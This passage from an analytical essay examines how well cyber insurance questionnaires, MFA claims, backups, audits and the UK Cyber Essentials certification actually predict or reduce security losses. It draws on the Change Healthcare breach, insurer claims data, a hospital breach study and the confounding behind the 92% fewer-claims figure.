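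A firm with 95% MFA coverage is much safer than a firm with none, but about seven times as likely to have a compromised account as a firm with full coverage. The real difference may be larger, because attackers can search for the unprotected accounts. The firms with 95% and full coverage would probably give the same truthful answer to a question about MFA.

The gaps are often in predictable places. *Practical MFA for the Enterprise* points to service accounts, which software uses to log in to other software. No person is there to confirm the login, so these accounts cannot go through the usual MFA enrolment, and organisations that claim to require MFA everywhere routinely leave them uncovered. Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls* adds executives who refuse to enrol and old connections between systems that nobody knew were still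 active.

The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 began with a gap of this kind. Change passes claims and payments between US doctors, pharmacies, insurers and government programmes. UnitedHealth Group bought it for $13 billion in 2022, around the time that Change's own experts were publishing security advice, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024). UnitedHealth required MFA throughout the company, as ArcaMax reports. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Witty (2024), in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*, gave Congress this account of what happened:

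1. On February 12, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a portal that gave remote access to desktops. The portal did not have MFA.
2. From there they moved through Change's other systems and copied data.
3. On February 21, nine days after the first login, they launched ransomware that encrypted Change's systems.
4. UnitedHealth did not yet know how they had got in, so it cut the connections to Change's data centres. This kept the attack from spreading but also shut down many of the services that Change provided.

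By March 7, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again, but medical claims and payments took longer. UnitedHealth eventually estimated that the breach affected 192.7 million people, according to TechTarget's *Change Healthcare data breach victim count rises to 193 million*.

MFA on every other login would not have stopped the intruders from getting in. The missing MFA explains their entry better than it explains the scale of the damage, because the later steps also depended on other controls. Better monitoring might have caught the intruders during those nine days, and tighter limits on what each account could do might have slowed them down.

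Woods used the case to show regulators that a yes or no gives too little information. NAIC records him saying that Change had MFA in some places, so if an underwriter had asked whether the company required MFA, the honest answer would have been yes. Marsh McLennan's question about all remote logins would have been better, because the correct answer was no. But whoever filled in the form would have had to know about the portal. The Record quotes Witty describing Change as a 40-year-old company with many generations of technology, so that person might easily not have known.

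### How often gaps lead to losses

Change Healthcare is a single case, chosen because it was so large. Data from Cisco Talos, which investigates attacks on companies, give a better idea of how common such gaps are. In the first quarter of 2024, failure to implement MFA properly was the underlying cause of 21% of the incidents Talos worked on. In another 25%, a user approved a login request that the attacker had triggered, which can happen even at a firm with MFA on every account.

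Resilience's *What nearly five years of claims data reveals about manufacturing cyber risk* attributes about 26% of the insurer's losses from manufacturers to misconfigured MFA, which includes MFA that a firm failed to enforce on every account. Having no MFA accounted for 8%. Risk & Insurance's *MFA Misconfiguration Is the Costliest Point of Failure in Manufacturing Cyber Claims* (2026) quotes Resilience's conclusion that "implementation quality matters as much as implementation itself".

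These are shares of total losses, though, and most manufacturers may well have MFA. If 90% of them did, missing MFA would have cost firms without it nearly three times as much, on average, as misconfigured MFA cost firms with it. The two averages would be equal only if about 76% of manufacturers had MFA. The figures also depend heavily on a few large claims. Ransomware made up about 12% of the claims but 90% of the losses, and the most expensive event began with misconfigured MFA. Without that event, misconfigured MFA's 26% share might be far lower.

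Team Cymru reports that Coalition's claims data shows no measurable reduction in risk from MFA at the level of the organisation. It gives no sample size, method or margin of error, so this could mean that the effect is close to zero or that Coalition had too few customers without MFA to detect one. Woods also found in the same data that stolen credentials and a lack of enforced MFA were behind roughly half of the break-ins through devices such as VPNs and firewalls. If so, enforcing MFA should prevent many incidents. Both findings could be true if many of the firms that say they have MFA don't enforce it on those devices, in which case an insurer would learn very little from their answers.

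Marsh McLennan's 2025 study compared types of MFA. *No MFA, No Policy* (Herzenstein, 2026) describes a weakness in ordinary codes and approval requests. An attacker sends the victim to a site that relays the real login page. The victim enters the password and completes the MFA check, the real site issues a session cookie (a small file that keeps the user logged in), and the attacker copies it. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a hardware security key, ties its response to the real website's address, so a response given on the attacker's site doesn't work.

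Phishing-resistant MFA has a clear technical advantage over other kinds, but the difference in claims was small. Marsh McLennan found that it was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach, or a signal strength of about 1.1. According to Herzenstein, the analysts derived the 9% figure by comparing two signal strengths and did not measure it directly. Firms that buy security keys may also be more careful in general, in which case the keys would account for less than 9%.

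Herzenstein, whose employer sells login products, reports that MFA now ranks well down Marsh McLennan's list of controls and argues that this is because nearly every firm says it has MFA. That can't be the whole explanation, because near-universal adoption doesn't by itself push the signal strength ratio towards 1. In 2023, 96% of clients had hardening, and it still had the highest ratio by far. MFA's low ratio is easier to explain if many firms that answer yes have gaps in their MFA, or if most incidents have little to do with MFA.

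### Backups and the ability to restore them

Backups raise the same problem because they mainly affect severity, which Marsh McLennan's 2023 study did not cover. Severity and frequency can move in opposite directions. In Coalition's 2025 results, as reported by Risk & Insurance, claims frequency rose by 3% while the average loss fell by 19%, so the expected cost per policy fell by about 17%. Coalition credited stronger security practices and faster incident response, which could include better backups among many other things.

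*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* summarises the most relevant evidence, a 2022 study by Arete, which helps firms respond to attacks, and the research company Cyentia. They found no statistical difference in how often ransomware victims with and without backups paid the ransom, but they did find a difference between victims that were able to recover and those that were not.

| | Able to recover | Not able to recover |
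|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which the firm paid | 65% | 84% |
| Share of the original demand paid | 38% | 54% |

If the second row describes firms that paid, the expected payment was about 25 cents per dollar demanded for firms that could recover and 45 cents for firms that couldn't. An insurer would want to know in advance which group a client belongs to.

Woods and Seymour call this finding "somewhat tautological", and they have a point. A firm that can restore its systems has less need to buy the attackers' key, and the investigators may have judged this ability only after the attack. The finding also doesn't prove that being able to recover led firms to pay less often. The same study linked MFA to fewer ransom payments, even though MFA can't restore data, so better-run firms may simply have paid less often.

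The contrast with the first result still suggests that many firms had backups but could not recover from them, since having backups was associated with no detectable difference in payment. The backups may have been out of date or incomplete, the firms may never have tried to restore them, or the attackers may have reached them too.

Witty told Congress that attackers had locked Change Healthcare's backup systems, which delayed the restoration of its services, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. Physicians Practice (2024) reports that the attack affected both the main and the backup data environments, and that the age of the technology added to the delay. Witty testified that the team replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt the data centre network and core services. An underwriter who had asked whether Change had backups would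 have been told yes, but that answer would have been a poor guide to how long recovery would take.

Witty's stated reason for paying the $22 million ransom was to protect patients' data. The attackers had already copied that data, so even a perfect backup would not have removed his reason to pay. A firm that can recover its systems is under less pressure to pay for a key, but it may still pay to stop criminals from publishing what they took. This may partly explain why 65% of the firms that could recover paid anyway.

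A restoration test is the obvious way to find out before an attack whether recovery will work. IBM's 2023 study of data breaches offers some indirect support. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that the study linked 26 factors to the cost of a breach, and that having and testing an incident response plan was among the three associated with the largest savings. But testing a response plan can mean only talking through a scenario, which would not reveal a backup that fails to load.

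### Better questions and direct checks

Much of this evidence counts more against vague questions than against checking controls. Marsh McLennan used a questionnaire to learn about phishing-resistant MFA and the benefits of covering more computers with EDR. In 2023 its analysts had reduced even the graded answers to yes or no, discarding information that clients had already supplied. More detailed questions may also have cleared up an odd result from that year, in which basic monitoring scored higher than advanced monitoring. Risk & Insurance reports that in the 2025 study, firms with round-the-clock monitoring and up-to-date threat intelligence had substantially stronger signals than firms with a basic set-up.

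The same study found that the quality of staff training mattered more than its frequency. Help Net Security reports that realistic phishing exercises and up-to-date material were associated with better results than holding more sessions was. Insurance Portal quotes Marsh McLennan's analysts as concluding that how well a firm implements a control may matter as much as having it. The analysts reached much the same view as Woods and Seymour, though they still relied on a form.

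The two top-ranked measures in Woods and Seymour's review, patching speed and attack surface, also support this reply. Both reflect how people run a network, and an outsider can observe a good part of each with a scan. An insurer can ask checkable questions about how a firm runs its controls, such as what percentage of accounts have MFA, which ones are exempt, how quickly the firm installed its last ten critical patches, and when it last restored a full system from a backup that its ordinary administrators cannot delete.

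More specific questions can still get false answers. Herzenstein describes how International Control Services told its insurer, Travelers, that it used MFA for administrative and privileged access. MFA protected only its firewall, and ransomware attackers exploited an administrator account without it. Travelers sued in July 2022 to cancel the policy, and the following month both sides agreed to treat it as void from the start. Travelers had asked a good question but could not tell from the answer that it was false.

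Firms don't need to lie for this to happen. Scott Stransky, who leads cyber risk research at Marsh McLennan, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies put MFA on some systems so they can rightfully say they have it. Others may not know where their gaps are. The threat of losing cover gives firms a reason to check, but may come too late to help. The city of Hamilton, Ontario, had MFA in some departments when ransomware struck in February 2024. According to Herzenstein, the city's policy didn't cover losses whose root cause was missing MFA, so about C$5 million in claims went unpaid.

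Insurers can verify some answers themselves. Herzenstein reports that they increasingly ask for exported login policies and for logs showing that the firm enforces them. External scans are cheaper but reveal less. A scan might have found Change's remote-access portal, but it might not have revealed that MFA was missing, because many login pages ask for the second factor only after the user has entered a correct password. A scan of internet-facing systems also can't establish whether a backup will restore. Someone has to run the restoration and record how long it takes and what is missing, which comes close to measuring an outcome.

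These checks also require more access and more work from the firm. A large company can export its login records, but most of Coalition's policyholders are small businesses. Woods told regulators that such firms can't deal with the 3,000 to 4,000 software vulnerabilities that appear each month, so Coalition picks out the ones attackers are most likely to exploit and notifies the affected customers. A firm with so little capacity may have to guess when a form asks for its exact MFA coverage. An insurer would probably learn more about small firms by running the checks itself than by sending a longer questionnaire.

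## The case that controls can be adopted for show

Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, compared 68 insurance application forms with three security standards. They explain that many insurers rely mainly on the form, particularly for small firms that pay small premiums, because following it up with interviews, site visits, scans or audits takes a lot of work. A firm that answers "yes" to a question about a control then gets the same credit whether it uses the control properly or has it only for show.

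Sceptics think that when outsiders reward a practice they can see, organisations may supply the visible part and skip the rest, which is usually the expensive part. They have in mind a firm that wanted the certificate or the insurance policy, got it, and never intended to change how its staff work. A firm with partial MFA coverage is different because it may still be trying to extend that coverage to everyone. If outsiders ask the first kind of firm for more detail, it may only produce more paperwork.

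### Why organisations adopt practices they don't use

The sceptics' explanation comes from institutional theory, a branch of sociology. According to this theory, organisations depend on the approval of regulators, customers, investors and peers, who share ideas about what a properly run organisation should have, such as a code of ethics or a security policy. Adopting these things earns an organisation legitimacy, meaning outsiders' acceptance and endorsement. An organisation may therefore adopt them even if they do nothing for its performance.

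Following a new practice costs money and disrupts routines, so the easiest course is often to adopt it officially and leave daily work unchanged. Sociologists call this decoupling. Adoption is symbolic when an organization takes up a practice to look legitimate but doesn't build it into daily work, and substantive when it does. Symbolic adoption doesn't require anyone to lie. A hospital can buy an encryption product, list it truthfully on a form and never train anyone to use it.

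Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, compare adopting controls for show to putting an alarm sticker in a window. Burglars say in interviews that such stickers deter them, and a sticker can do so even if the house has no alarm. This deterrence is probably weaker for computer networks, because an attacker who scans thousands of them for an open login page never sees an organization's security certificate.

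The theory also predicts that early adopters of a practice tend to want its benefits, while late adopters tend to want to look like everyone else. If that holds for security, a "yes" to having a control should mean less as the control spreads. Of Marsh McLennan's clients, 91% now have EDR, and the most recent buyers may have bought it only because an insurer insisted. The link between EDR and claims would then weaken even if the software hadn't changed. This may partly explain why Marsh McLennan found smaller effects in 2025 than in 2023.

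### Breaches at American hospitals

Angst and colleagues tested the theory using data from 2005 to 2013 on more than 5,000 US hospitals, about 80% of the total. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including antivirus software, a firewall, encryption and fingerprint scanners, and averaged the count over the years. They searched public lists of data breaches and found 938 that affected these hospitals.

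Nobody had recorded whether the hospitals used their technology properly. The researchers tried to infer it with a growth mixture model, which looks for hidden groups whose risk changes over time in different ways. It works in four steps:

1. Assume that there are two classes of hospital, and that nobody knows which hospital belongs to which.
2. Give each class its own path, in which the log odds of a breach (the logarithm of the odds) start at some level in 2005 and change by a constant amount each year. The number of security technologies can affect both the starting level and the yearly change.
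3. Find the two paths that best fit the recorded breaches, and use each hospital's breach history to estimate the probability that it belongs to each class.
4. Check which kinds of hospital tend to fall into each class.

In simplified form, the equation for one class is:

log odds of a breach = (a + b × S) + (c + d × S) × t

Here S is the hospital's average number of technologies and t is the number of years since 2005. The researchers expected more technology to go with fewer breaches overall. They also expected d to be negative in the substantive class and positive in the symbolic class, and only the prediction about the symbolic class was correct.

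| | b: effect of one more technology in 2005 | d: change in that effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect assumed for both classes | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| "Substantive" class | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| "Symbolic" class | −0.12 | 0.06 |

In the first row, hospitals with more technology had more breaches. Each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005 (a coefficient of 0.34), and this did not improve later.

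The coefficients reported by Angst and colleagues don't support their conclusion that security technology is effective only for substantive adopters, with a benefit that takes at least a year to appear. In the substantive class, more technology was associated with more breaches in 2005, and the yearly change was too small to distinguish from zero. By 2013, when t is 8, each additional technology added 0.38 + 8 × 0.02 = 0.54 to the log odds in the substantive class, and −0.12 + 8 × 0.06 = 0.36 in the symbolic class. Extra technology therefore looked worse for substantive adopters than for symbolic ones in every year of the study. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that substantive adopters did not improve, and describe those adopters' advantage as avoiding a decline.

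The overall risk did differ between the classes. For hospitals with an average amount of technology, the estimated chance of a breach rose steeply in the symbolic class and stayed fairly flat in the substantive class. By 2013 the gap was 38 percentage points. But the model formed the classes by separating different breach paths, so the difference between those paths isn't separate evidence for the theory.

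### Whether the hospitals earned the labels

The best evidence for the labels comes from the fourth step, because the model didn't use hospitals' characteristics to form the classes. The researchers had used institutional theory to predict that symbolic adopters would be older, smaller, for-profit, religious, slower to adopt new technology and members of smaller hospital groups. All six predictions were correct. A seventh, that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, was wrong, and the researchers argued afterwards that teaching and research require good IT.

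Most of these characteristics could lead to breaches even in hospitals that don't adopt controls for show. An old, small hospital, for example, may have outdated computers and little money to replace them. The theory also treats a lack of money as a cause of symbolic adoption, so a hospital that tries hard but can't afford to secure its systems properly would get the same label as one that only wants to look secure.

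The symbolic class must also be small. In 2013, 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (2.1%) had a breach. If hospitals in the symbolic class had at least a 38% chance of a breach, as the gap implies, they could have made up at most about 5% of all hospitals, because a larger class would have produced more breaches than there were. That is far less than one would expect if hospitals commonly adopted security for show. This estimate assumes that the model fits 2013 reasonably well.

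The way the researchers counted breaches may have helped create this small group. When a hospital group had a breach, they marked every hospital in it as breached, because most hospitals share a patient index with the rest of their group. This gave 515 breaches for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study that didn't count this way found 234 affected hospitals. A few breaches at large hospital groups could therefore look like a pattern across many hospitals. For-profit hospitals had about 83 times the odds of being in the symbolic class, although the 95% interval runs from about 6 to more than 1,000. Each additional hospital in a group reduced the odds by only about 2%. So a handful of for-profit chains with bad luck or poor security might account for much of the class.

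The researchers chose two classes because their theory called for two. At a reviewer's request, they also tried one class and three, and two fitted best. This is reasonable evidence that hospitals' breach histories don't all follow one path, but it can't establish that the paths differ because of how sincerely hospitals adopted their technology.

The finding that more technology was associated with more breaches doesn't depend on the labels. To check whether breaches had led hospitals to buy technology, Angst and colleagues compared purchases in one year with breaches in another, and the results barely changed. They suggest that publicity about new security systems attracts hackers. Hospitals with better tools may also discover breaches that others miss, since by one estimate the paper cites, only one in ten breaches becomes known. Whatever the reason, an insurer that ranked these hospitals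 by how many security products they owned would have given its best prices to hospitals with more reported breaches.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Researchers who study workplace accidents have developed a similar argument. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "the safety of work", which is the prevention of injury, from "safety work", which is what an organisation does to manage safety, such as risk assessments, safety meetings and written instructions. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) told a forum of Australian inspectors that safety itself depends on the surroundings, the people nearby, the tools and the way workers do the task.

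Safety work can prevent injuries only indirectly. Written instructions prevent an injury if workers read them, change what they do, and are safer as a result. If workers never read them, an inspector will still find the document in the file. Provan came across 26 pages of instructions for spraying weeds with a non-toxic weedkiller.

Provan and Rae think organisations do much of their safety work to convince outsiders. A worker may pause to look for hazards because it helps, but writes the check down so someone can see it later. Regulators encourage this because they can't watch most work as it happens. Even a water company's own staff may have to phone the supervisor to find a roadside repair crew, so the crew knows a visitor is coming. Pressure to meet written requirements leads to what Provan calls simulated compliance, in which people work one way for the inspector and another afterwards.

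According to Rae and Provan, evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence that the work is safe, which is much harder to obtain. They don't regard all of this as waste, because an organisation that did no safety work couldn't persuade others that it was doing enough, and might not be able to operate. Safety work can therefore serve a purpose for the organisation even when it prevents no injuries, so its presence is a poor guide to whether it prevents them. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety staff concentrated on administration, meetings and demonstrating safety to others. The staff had difficulty getting physical changes made, and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve.

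*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes activities that assure people a system is safe when nobody has good grounds for thinking so. A check is informative only if safe and unsafe systems tend to get different results. If 95% of safe sites and 95% of unsafe sites pass an inspection, a pass should not change an assessor's opinion. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) cites the official safety assessment of Britain's Nimrod aircraft as an example of "paper safety". The assessment concluded that the aircraft was safe but missed obvious risks.

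This argument rests on less data than the insurance studies do. Provan and Rae say that there is very little specific evidence connecting safety work with safe work, but that some safety work certainly helps. The lack of evidence is a reason to doubt the paperwork, but it is far from proof that the paperwork is useless.

### Whether audits make faking harder

An outside auditor may not catch a company that adopts controls for show, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who then has a reason to keep it happy. Companies often offer customers the results of such audits, either as a SOC 2 report (an auditor's opinion of their security controls) or as a certificate for ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security).

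In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused Delve, a start-up that automates this kind of certification, of faking evidence and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks (*Delve*, 2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes similarities between its clients' reports to standard templates. If the allegations are true, companies that relied on the certificates may be legally liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Kelly's *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (2026) urges company boards to question cheap SOC audits in general.

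Much stronger evidence comes from a field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Certain factories there had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The rules looked strict, since auditors could lose their licence for false reports and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

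The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring.
- Technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

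Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, Duflo and colleagues state in a summary of the research that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Even if all 7 plants in every hundred that failed were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed, or 56%. For a regulator who knew nothing else about a plant, a clean audit should have lowered the estimated chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best. The audits were almost as uninformative as an inspection that safe and unsafe sites pass equally often.

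The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the new system almost certainly caused these changes. The comparisons of insured firms and hospitals can't support such a strong causal claim. The researchers tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The auditors were also measuring pollution, which a second team could measure again a couple of weeks later. An auditor could recheck MFA login records in much the same way, but would find it harder to recheck whether managers take their risk assessments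 seriously.

Evidence about audits of safety practices is thinner and more mixed. Angst and colleagues cite a study by Levin, who found that US hospitals facing active inspections and enforcement were more likely to adopt quality programmes in substance. But Ben Hutchinson's study of 327 corrective actions that followed safety audits, discussed in the podcast episode *Do audits improve the safety of work?*, found only a weak connection with physical improvements. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, note that few researchers have studied how well safety audits work.

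How much an insurer needs to check depends on how much a firm gains by lying. Suppose a firm saves $1,000 a year by falsely claiming to have a control, and has a 1.5% annual chance of a $116,000 loss. If the insurer always discovers the lie after a loss and refuses to pay, lying costs the firm an average of $1,740 a year, which is more than it saves. If the insurer discovers only half of such lies, the average cost falls to $870 and lying becomes profitable. If the insurer checks a random fifth of clients each year, a penalty of just over $5,000 would deter the lie, even if the firm never had a loss.

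Such penalties deter only firms that know their answer is false. If the form asks only whether a hospital has an encryption product, a hospital that owns one but never uses it can truthfully answer yes. To discover that the product is unused, someone has to test the control itself, for example by picking a laptop at random and trying to read its files without the password.

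## Do controls reduce losses, or do safer organisations adopt them?

A firm could pass every test of its encryption, logins and backups and still have avoided incidents for other reasons. Criminals may never have noticed it, or its managers may be careful about everything, including things no insurer asks about. A government that urges every business to adopt a control needs to know whether the control itself prevents losses, because the advice helps only if it does.

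### Threat, exposure and security

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, proposed a causal model that keeps these explanations apart. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review paper in computer security.) In the model, harm takes two steps. An attack may or may not lead to a compromise, meaning that the attacker gets in, and the compromise may or may not do serious damage. Three hidden factors affect what happens:

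- Threat is how many attackers are trying, and how skilled they are.
- Exposure is how much the organisation has that attackers can reach or take, such as computers, customer records and money.
- Security is how well the organisation keeps attackers out and limits the damage.

Nobody can measure a firm's security directly, so researchers rely on visible indicators, such as which controls it has or how many ports (channels through which its computers accept connections) it leaves open. CyBOK's *Security Economics*, part of a reference guide to the field, treats the hidden security level as the cause of fewer compromises and the indicators only as signs of it. On this view, a firm that adds a control just to satisfy an insurer improves the indicator without becoming more secure. This fits written policies better than open ports, since closing a port removes a way in even at a badly run firm.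 Many controls are probably both a sign of good security and a part of it. A ratio like Marsh McLennan's, calculated for one control at a time, combines the control's own effect with that of the firm's overall security.

Good management therefore tends to make controls look more effective than they are. Threat and exposure tend to have the opposite effect, because firms that expect attacks buy more protection and still have more incidents. Suppose that a control halves any firm's risk of an incident, and that 2,000 of 10,000 firms are heavily targeted. 90% of those firms have the control, but only 20% of the others do.

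| | Firms | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily targeted, with the control | 1,800 | 72 | 4% |
| Heavily targeted, without it | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Lightly targeted, with the control | 1,600 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Lightly targeted, without it | 6,400 | 64 | 1% |
| All firms with the control | 3,400 | 80 | 2.35% |
| All firms without it | 6,600 | 80 | 1.21% |

If every firm adopted the control, incidents would fall from 160 to 120. But overall, firms with the control have nearly twice the incident rate of firms without it (a signal strength of 0.52), so an analyst who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the control was harmful.

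A similar effect may explain why Marsh McLennan's clients with MFA on administrator accounts had slightly more incidents than clients without it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives the example of financial firms, which have many incidents despite investing in the best controls, because criminals target them more. Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can even link installing updates to more compromises. When researchers account for threat and exposure, security indicators do help explain which organisations attackers compromise, especially if researchers combine several indicators.

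### Where the 92% figure comes from

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five kinds of control: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt software updates. The basic certificate requires a self-assessment that the organisation's board signs off and an outside body checks. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of the organisation's systems. According to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, the government chose these controls after its specialists investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of the five would have stopped them.

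The scheme's reported benefit has grown quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Annual Review 2022* reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. The next year's review put the reduction in claims at 80%, and by October 2024 the figure was 92%. These correspond to signal strengths of 2.5, 5 and 12.5. The basic controls didn't change, so the increase is more likely to reflect a change in who held the insurance or how claims were counted than a fivefold improvement in the scheme.

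The 80% figure comes from a comparison of 2022 claims between certified organisations and uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). Anne W attributes the 92% figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. That insurer is American International Group (AIG), according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, the company that runs the scheme.

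The free policy provides £25,000 of cover to UK organisations that have a turnover below £20 million, certify their whole organisation and opt in. The uncertified organisations in the comparison group must therefore have got the same policy some other way, perhaps by paying for it. The evaluation and the government statements that quote these figures don't explain who the uncertified organisations were, how many there were or how many claims they made.

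The two groups could differ in ways unrelated to the five controls. A firm that pays for cyber insurance may expect trouble. A firm that gets it free may forget about it, or may have a larger policy elsewhere and claim on that instead. Some certified firms told Pye Tait that they already had more cover from another insurer.

Suppose that certified firms would have had half as many incidents even without the controls, and that the controls halve the remainder. Suppose also that these firms claim on the free policy for 32% of their incidents, while the comparison group claims for every incident. Relative to the comparison group, certified firms would then make this share of claims:

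0.5 × 0.5 × 0.32 = 8%

That is a 92% reduction in claims, although the controls prevented only half of the incidents that would otherwise have happened. The published figure would be the same if the controls prevented none and certified firms were a quarter as likely as others to have an incident even without them, or if the controls explained the whole reduction.

Ministers and officials have interpreted the 92% figure as the effect of the scheme. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech from October 2024, Clark, then cyber security minister, said that "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security, and then cited the figure. The UK government's press release *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* (February 2026) cites 92% fewer claims "last year" and adds "proving it works". The UK government's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025)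 supports the number with a footnote to statistics on certificates and a general web page about the scheme. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* restates it as "92% More resilient".

The 2025 summary also attributes the reduction to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", but the 80% figure compared organisations with and without a certificate. Many firms have the controls but no certificate. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of UK businesses reported having all five controls, while The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts the share of eligible organisations with a certificate at less than 1%. With so little take-up, certified organisations are unlikely to be typical.

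### What certified firms would have done anyway

Pye Tait's evaluation, which the government published on the day of Clark's speech, surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. Comparing how often the two groups suffered successful attacks might have partly answered this question, but Pye Tait didn't do so because many organisations have never suffered one and others are reluctant to disclose theirs. The evaluation relied mainly on what respondents believed. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. Organisations without certificates reported similarly high confidence in their own security, which Pye Tait attributes partly to overconfidence.

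The two groups are hard to compare. Certification bodies forwarded the survey to users, so nobody knows how many received it. For the other group, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses. Pye Tait weighted that group to resemble the users in size and location but could not match the organisations in other ways. At least one of the remaining differences matters, since 26% of users also followed ISO 27001, compared with 11% of the others. Users were also more worried about a successful attack (5.8 out of 10, against 3.7). The evaluators see this as a sign of greater awareness, but some users may have been more worried because they were bigger targets.

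Pye Tait also asked users how fully they would have adopted each of the five kinds of control if they had never become certified. Average answers on a scale from 1 to 10 ranged from 8.4 for updates, configuration and user access to 9.2 for firewalls, and the most common answer for every kind was 10. If users are right, the scheme changed little, and most of the difference in claims would exist without it. The controls could still be effective, because a firewall protects a firm that would have installed one anyway.

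Users may be wrong about what they would have done without the scheme. Pye Tait warns that it is easy to believe in hindsight that one would have done the sensible thing. A manager at one large business said the scheme had drawn attention to 500 or 600 machines at the end of their working lives, which nobody would otherwise have been tracking. Marl International, which makes LED lighting, found during its first self-assessment that it already met around 90% of the requirements. The scheme may therefore help mainly by revealing a few gaps in firms that were already fairly secure.

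The evaluation gives even less support to Clark's claim that organisations have fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require suppliers to be certified. Of the users who answered a question about this, 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to judge.

The phrase "proving it works" has support, because certified firms claim less often on one particular policy and security specialists can explain how each of the five controls blocks common attacks. This is good reason to expect the controls to prevent some incidents, but it doesn't justify telling a small business that a certificate will cut its risk by 92% or any other specific amount.

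### How much depends on size

Exposure can explain far more of the variation than anything else in the data. In the study of web-hosting companies, size explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and security indicators explained only another 3%.

Controls may matter more than this result suggests. A count of abuse is largely a measure of size, because a company that hosts a million websites will have more criminal ones than an equally careful company that hosts a hundred. The indicators explain about a tenth of the variation that size does not (3 of the remaining 29 percentage points). A control also explains no variation if every company has it, however many attacks it stops. The result does show that researchers who ignore size can easily credit or blame a control for differences that size produced.

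*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, found revenue to be the best predictor of claims. Patching speed was the best predictor among the technical measures.

These two studies also complicate the review's top-ranked measure, reducing the attack surface. Woods and Seymour count both as evidence that attack surface is the strongest predictor of incidents, but they acknowledge that a firm can't reduce its revenue or number of customers without shrinking its business, and they call this part of the attack surface irreducible. A firm can close unneeded ports and remove unused software, but the evidence for those measures comes from fewer studies than the overall ranking suggests.

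### An effect that MFA shouldn't have

A researcher can sometimes expose confounding by testing an outcome that the control has no obvious way of affecting, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. If the control still appears to affect it, some other difference between the firms is probably responsible.

In a 2022 study of ransomware victims by Arete and Cyentia, 69% of victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA is unlikely to explain this difference directly, because the criminals had already got in and MFA doesn't restore locked files. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with MFA tend to have more mature security in general, which also helps them recover.

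MFA could have had some indirect effect, for example by protecting the accounts that control backups and so making the backups harder for attackers to delete. The gap of 12 percentage points could also be due to chance if the groups were small, say 50 victims each. But if general maturity explains most of the gap, differences in maturity made firms without MFA about 1.17 times as likely to pay. Several of Marsh McLennan's 2025 results are no larger than that, including the signal strength of 1.15 for rehearsing incident response. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different outcomes, but a difference that small could exist even if rehearsals prevented nothing.

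### Firms that look harder find more

Detection bias arises when a control affects how many incidents people notice as well as how many happen. Suppose 100 firms without monitoring software suffer ten break-ins and notice three. Another 100 firms have monitoring, which halves break-ins to five, and they notice four. The firms with monitoring report a third more incidents even though they had half as many.

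Cyber Essentials may have a similar effect, since 64% of users told Pye Tait that certification makes them better at identifying common attacks. A survey that asked certified and uncertified firms how many attacks they had suffered could therefore make the scheme look useless or even harmful.

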